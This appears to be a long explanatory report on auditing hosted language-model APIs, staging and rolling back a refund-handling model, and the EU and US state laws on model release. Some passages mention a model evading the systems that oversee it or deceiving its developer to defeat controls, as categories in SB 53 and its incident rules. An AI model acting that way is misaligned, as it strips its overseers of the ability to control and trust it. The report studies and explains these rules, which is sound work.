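If a model has open weights, customers who can't inspect a host's servers can run their own copy and compare its answers with the host's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that ranks a service's answers against those of a reference copy. If the models match, the service's answers should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 in place of the original, even when the service used the substitute for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a provider recognises benchmark questions and uses the advertised model only for those.

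A cheaper test checks whether a service has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 per year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a short multiple-choice benchmark. In laboratory trials, the test was at least about as accurate as the benchmark and could often detect a single extra training step.

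The researchers then watched 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, some for four months or more. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Some imbalance was likely because most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but the rates also differed. Hosts of open-weight models had about one suspected change per endpoint per year, while OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had about one per endpoint every four years, a rate based on only three changes.

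No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for token probabilities by using prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. With randomness switched off, an unchanged model gives both answers over repeated requests, because tiny rounding differences break the tie. A small change to the weights usually makes the model give the same answer every time. If the two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row. The researchers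 therefore used five prompts, which reduces the chance of this happening on all of them to about 0.1%.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who kept using the old name were getting a model they might never have tested.

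Neither of these cheaper tests would detect that a host had used the wrong model from the first day. This is a particular concern with the resellers that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) calls shadow APIs, because the customer has no direct contact with the company running the model. A customer should therefore compare a new service with a trusted reference once, then use a cheaper test to watch for changes. If that test detects a change, the customer should repeat the acceptance tests, since the change may be harmless.

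### Acceptance tests and shadow traffic

The offline comparison tested version 12 on past questions. An acceptance test tries the whole deployment candidate on the job it will do. Support staff and a varied group of customers could use the app to return a damaged item, cancel half an order, or ask for a refund they aren't entitled to. The app would use the real prompt and policy data, but pretend money. The test needs to check the model's actions as well as its answers, because the model could answer correctly and then refund the wrong order.

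Next, the retailer can use shadow traffic. Each real question goes to both versions, but the customer sees only version 11's answer. Staff or a grading model compares the two answers later. This tests version 12 on current questions at full volume without exposing customers to its mistakes.

The shadow copy of version 12 must use a simulated refund tool, because if it could reach the live payment system, both versions might refund the same order. Shadow traffic is a poor test of conversations. After the first answer, the customer is replying to version 11, so the retailer has to let version 12 answer live customers to learn whether it would calm them down or confuse them.

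### How many requests it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose version 12 has a fault that makes it approve a refund for the wrong order once in every 10,000 requests. If each request has probability p of triggering a failure, and requests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n requests is:

(1 − p)^n

After 1,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that the failure hasn't appeared. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the retailer needs (1 − p)^n to be 5%, which takes about 30,000 requests. At 20,000 requests per day, the time this takes depends on the share sent to version 12.

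| Share of requests sent to version 12 | Requests per day | Days to reach 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 150 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 6 |
| 100%, live or as shadow traffic | 20,000 | 1.5 |

A week without failures among 1% of customers is therefore almost no evidence about a failure this rare. Shadow traffic can provide the same number of requests in a day and a half. But real requests aren't fully independent, so a fault that affects only gift receipts might never appear in October and then appear hundreds of times after Christmas.

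A failure can also go unnoticed. A customer who receives someone else's refund may keep quiet, and the log will show a successful payment. If people notice a fraction d of failures, the chance of missing the problem becomes (1 − pd)^n. With d at 1 in 20, the retailer would need about 600,000 requests for a 95% chance of noticing at least one failure. By then, about 60 wrong refunds would have gone out. Automatically checking that every refund matches the customer's own order could raise d to nearly 1, which would help far more than waiting longer.

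Common failures raise a different problem because version 11 has them too. Suppose version 11 gives wrong refund advice 5% of the time and version 12 gives it 6% of the time. The retailer would need to grade about 6,400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a one-sided 5% test. The first live stage is better for finding crashes and other obvious faults than for determining which version gives slightly better advice.

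### Expanding the rollout and going back

The first small group of live users is often called a canary. GitLab turns on a new model for a small percentage of users, watches its performance, and gradually raises the percentage. If problems appear, staff switch the new model off. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a model version so that nobody changes models mid-conversation. It should also write down beforehand what would stop the expansion, such as a single refund to the wrong person.

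Before the first stage, the team should rehearse returning to version 11 with a few staff conversations, timing how long version 12 keeps answering after the switch begins. Version 11 needs its old settings, data definitions, prompt and tool definitions, and enough servers to handle every customer again. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, which would be a long time for a model that can spend money.

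The rehearsal should include unfinished conversations. After a rollback, version 11 would have to continue from messages and tool calls that version 12 wrote. Kimi K2 made faulty tool calls after reading a history from another system, and version 11 could have similar trouble. The retailer might restart those conversations or pass them to a person.

If version 12 issues 1,000 refunds per day and 1% of them are wrong, the retailer will have made 30 wrong payments by the time a team that takes three days to notice restores version 11. Restoring it won't recover that money. The retailer could hold each refund for a day before paying it, so that staff can stop the most recent ten. It should also record which model version issued each refund, so staff can find the others and try to recover the money. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer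 should require a person's approval or not give the model that ability.

### What Australia requires of its agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) separates what government agencies must do from what they should do. It doesn't apply to the retailer, but it covers many of the same checks.

| Check | Status in the standard |
|---|---|
| Acceptance tests with varied users in realistic situations | Must |
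| Readiness checks covering code, model and data | Must |
| Phased rollout | Must |
| Periodic tests after deployment | Must |
| Thorough retesting after changes, for example by comparing two versions on past data | Should |
| A test environment that mirrors production | Should |
| Automatic return to the last stable version after a critical failure | Should |
| Shadow traffic | Not named in the testing and deployment chapters |

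The standard is less consistent about rollback than the table suggests. Agencies must control model versions, and the guidance under that rule includes setting up a way to return to earlier models. But the detailed rollback measures are only recommendations, and they do not specifically include a rehearsal.

The requirement for a phased rollout also doesn't specify the rollout's size or length. An agency could give a new model to 1% of users for an hour and reasonably claim to have met the requirement, although the model might receive only a few requests in that time. The agency needs something like the exposure calculation to choose a share of users and a duration that could reveal the failures it worries about.

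In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added rules for AI agents. Agencies must test whether an agent chooses the right tool and passes it accurate details. They must also maintain human oversight, and the guidance says this includes a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Any intervention in a refund would have to happen before the payment leaves the retailer's account.

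## When the law treats a model as released

A developer's legal duties depend on what it does with a model, not on whether it calls the model a candidate, a preview or a finished product. Each law has its own term for the relevant act, such as "placing on the market" in the European Union and "deploying" in California. A model can therefore count as released while its developer still calls it a preview. Some duties begin earlier, when only employees are using the model.

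### Placing a model on the EU market

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines three acts:

- *Making available on the market* means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the supplier charges for it.
- *Placing on the market* means making it available there for the first time.
- *Putting into service* means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. This term covers complete systems, not models by themselves.

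The retailer puts a system into service when it launches version 12 in its app for EU customers. The duties in this section mostly fall on whoever places the underlying model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement.

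Under the first definition, it makes no difference whether a preview is free or carries a warning label. Mistral probably placed Large 4 on the market when it opened the preview, 23 days before anyone could download the weights. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a public preview is unlikely to qualify for the exemption even if the provider calls it a test.

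Uploading weights to a public repository also counts as release. The Act excuses publishers of free and open-source models from some documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption covers only models without systemic risk whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them. GLM-5.3's licence requires some large companies to pass a security review first, so it would probably not qualify.

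**Internal use.** A model can count as placed on the market even if only its developer uses it. The Act's recitals exempt internal use only if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Claude writes most of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. If an unreleased model took over that work, a regulator could argue that its use had become essential to the products Anthropic sells. It is unsettled how much internal use must contribute to a product to count as "essential".

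The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, even though every edit changes the root hash. For example, a preview, its final version and a later update can legally count as one model, though they are three separate artifacts.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common estimate is:

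training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the retailer started from a model with 30 billion parameters that its developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and the retailer would have to use more than a third of that, or 9 × 10^23, to become a model provider. Training version 12 on 100 million tokens of customer conversations takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which is 50,000 times less than that threshold.

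### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, which can be months before release. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

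The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must:

1. identify the model's systemic risks and test for them,
2. decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already set,
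3. add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable, and
4. write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and which conditions would undermine that conclusion. If the developer states those conditions honestly, the AI Office can check for them after release. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and it may not have the full version on launch day, because a signatory can deliver it up to 15 business days late if the signatory provides an interim report immediately and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith.

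The code also requires the developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the developer searched early enough and found nobody suitable, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already assessed and accepted. To meet that second exception, the new model must do no better on relevant tests of dangerous ability and have no known difference that would increase the risk.

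This is close to METR's reasoning about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have qualified by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra was much better at cyberattacks. But the developer makes the comparison itself and has some incentive to find two models similar.

### California's definition of "deploy"

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

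California's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out many powerful models. Mistral lists about 52 billion active parameters for Large 4. By the estimate above, reaching that threshold would have taken about 320 trillion training tokens, while publishers of large open models typically report tens of trillions. Reaching the EU's systemic-risk threshold would have taken about 32 trillion. The estimate omits much of the reinforcement learning, but Large 4 could plausibly fall under the EU's strictest rules and outside California's.

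A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The basic report covers the release date, intended uses, and restrictions on use. A large developer, meaning one whose annual revenue including affiliates is above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information is enough. It is therefore legal to publish everything on launch day, as OpenAI did with Astra's detailed evidence.

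SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification requires a new report. A developer could set a threshold high enough to update a model many times without a new report.

Letting employees use a model isn't deployment, because they aren't a third party, but it still creates duties for a large developer. The developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems overseeing it. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

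Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but it is debatable whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was one. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion might not apply here, because the test was designed to measure the agents' skill at attacking rather than to make them deceive OpenAI. Even so, someone would have to show both the deception and the increase in risk.

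### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "deploy" the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also excludes access that is mainly for research.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
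| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million | The same | The same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large developers |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

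All three penalty provisions apply to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report, but these provisions set no fine if it doesn't.

The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no start date, so it presumably takes effect when the law does, in 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under frameworks that Illinois doesn't require until a year later. Most could use the framework they wrote for California.

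Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and they will assess its internal controls. A developer could pass by following a framework with very high risk thresholds. The audits are annual, so a developer could release several models between them.

The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the public version may omit trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the law exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to receive some.

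New York has been preparing to enforce its law since October 2026. It opened a registration portal, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries on internal use. New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and help review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre gives the state some outside expertise without requiring audits.

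Congress could still replace parts of these laws. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, described a revision that would let more protective state laws survive. She hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois's audits would probably survive under that revision, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective.

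### Applying the rules to three moves

Suppose a large developer has trained a model above every threshold. It gives a checkpoint to an outside evaluator, then opens a free preview, and finally publishes the weights. The state column assumes that all three laws are fully in force.

| Move | European Union | California, New York and Illinois | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a checkpoint to an evaluator | Probably not placing on the market | Not deployment, so no transparency report | Whether evaluation is the primary purpose if the tester also uses the model for its own work |
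| Opening a free preview | Placing on the market, so the Code's model report is due | Deployment, so a transparency report is due | Whether a small or anonymous preview counts as evaluation |
| Publishing the weights | Making available again, which may require an updated model report | Deployment, with a new report if the model is new or substantially modified | Whether publishing unchanged weights requires a new report |

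For the first move, an evaluator like METR easily fits the exception. Anthropic's partners in Mythos Preview are a harder case. They may have helped Anthropic evaluate the model, but Anthropic invited them to apply it to defensive cybersecurity, which sounds more like use than evaluation. The developer should record each partner's purpose before granting access.

The argument that a free preview is also for evaluation is weak when thousands of people use the model for ordinary work. It is stronger on LMArena, whose visitors come to compare anonymous models. If the evaluation exception didn't apply there, the developer would have to publish a transparency report, which would make it hard to keep the model anonymous.

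The biggest gap concerns the third move, from API access to published weights. A developer that publishes the same weights it already offers through an API hasn't modified the model. The state laws, read literally, therefore require no new transparency report, even though the move can't be undone. Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, this move is a reason to retest. The EU code probably requires an updated report, because the original case for accepting the risk may have relied on controls that downloaded copies don't have.

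In Illinois, a developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. A hosted model stops being available when its developer switches it off, but it isn't clear when deployment ends for a model whose weights have been published.

### How OpenAI turns the law into a process

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, covers California's law and the EU code but doesn't mention New York or Illinois. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code.

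Before deployment, OpenAI tests a covered model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with three risk tiers. The top cyber tier closely matches the Critical level that OpenAI applied to Astra. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why and note foreseeable conditions that could change that conclusion. One document then serves as both the EU model report and California's transparency report, and OpenAI publishes details in a system card.

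After release, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the EU report for its most capable models. It won't update the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI may also run a lighter set of tests on an updated model to help decide whether the model needs more safeguards or its report needs an update.

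Using one process for both laws avoids duplicate work, but the framework is less specific than the code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from independent evaluators, whereas the code requires outside tests unless an exception applies. The framework also covers internally deployed models only "in some cases". OpenAI may do more in practice, and signing the code commits it to the code's terms.

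OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but it has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the one California's law requires it to follow. A company that breaks its designated framework can be fined. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might not lead to a fine, unless a prosecutor could show that OpenAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

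California's law also lets developers change the binding document. They must publish any "material modification" and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". A developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons afterwards. It is unsettled whether the old published rule still binds the developer in the meantime. OpenAI's framework requires the company to show material changes to a board committee, which makes it harder to change the rules quietly but doesn't give outsiders a say.

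### Which authorities can stop a release

None of these laws makes a developer wait for official approval. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would do so if an agency could extend it. The European Commission has the strongest power to intervene. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but a fine won't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

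California's law mainly requires disclosure, and its text gives no agency the power to block a release. But it does make a developer's own promises legally enforceable. If OpenAI deployed a model after judging its remaining risk unacceptable, it would violate its own framework, and the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

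New York and Illinois appear to go further. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement's listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts, and don't include evidence that a model is safe. The specified penalty is $1,000 per day plus any unpaid fees. A New York spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters how the state would act against a company that failed to register, and it is unclear whether a court would order such a company to switch off its models.

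The White House accord of September 29, 2026, gives the government no such power either. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

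The US government took a frontier model offline in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. It used export controls, which don't depend on whether a developer has published a safety report or how the developer labels the release.
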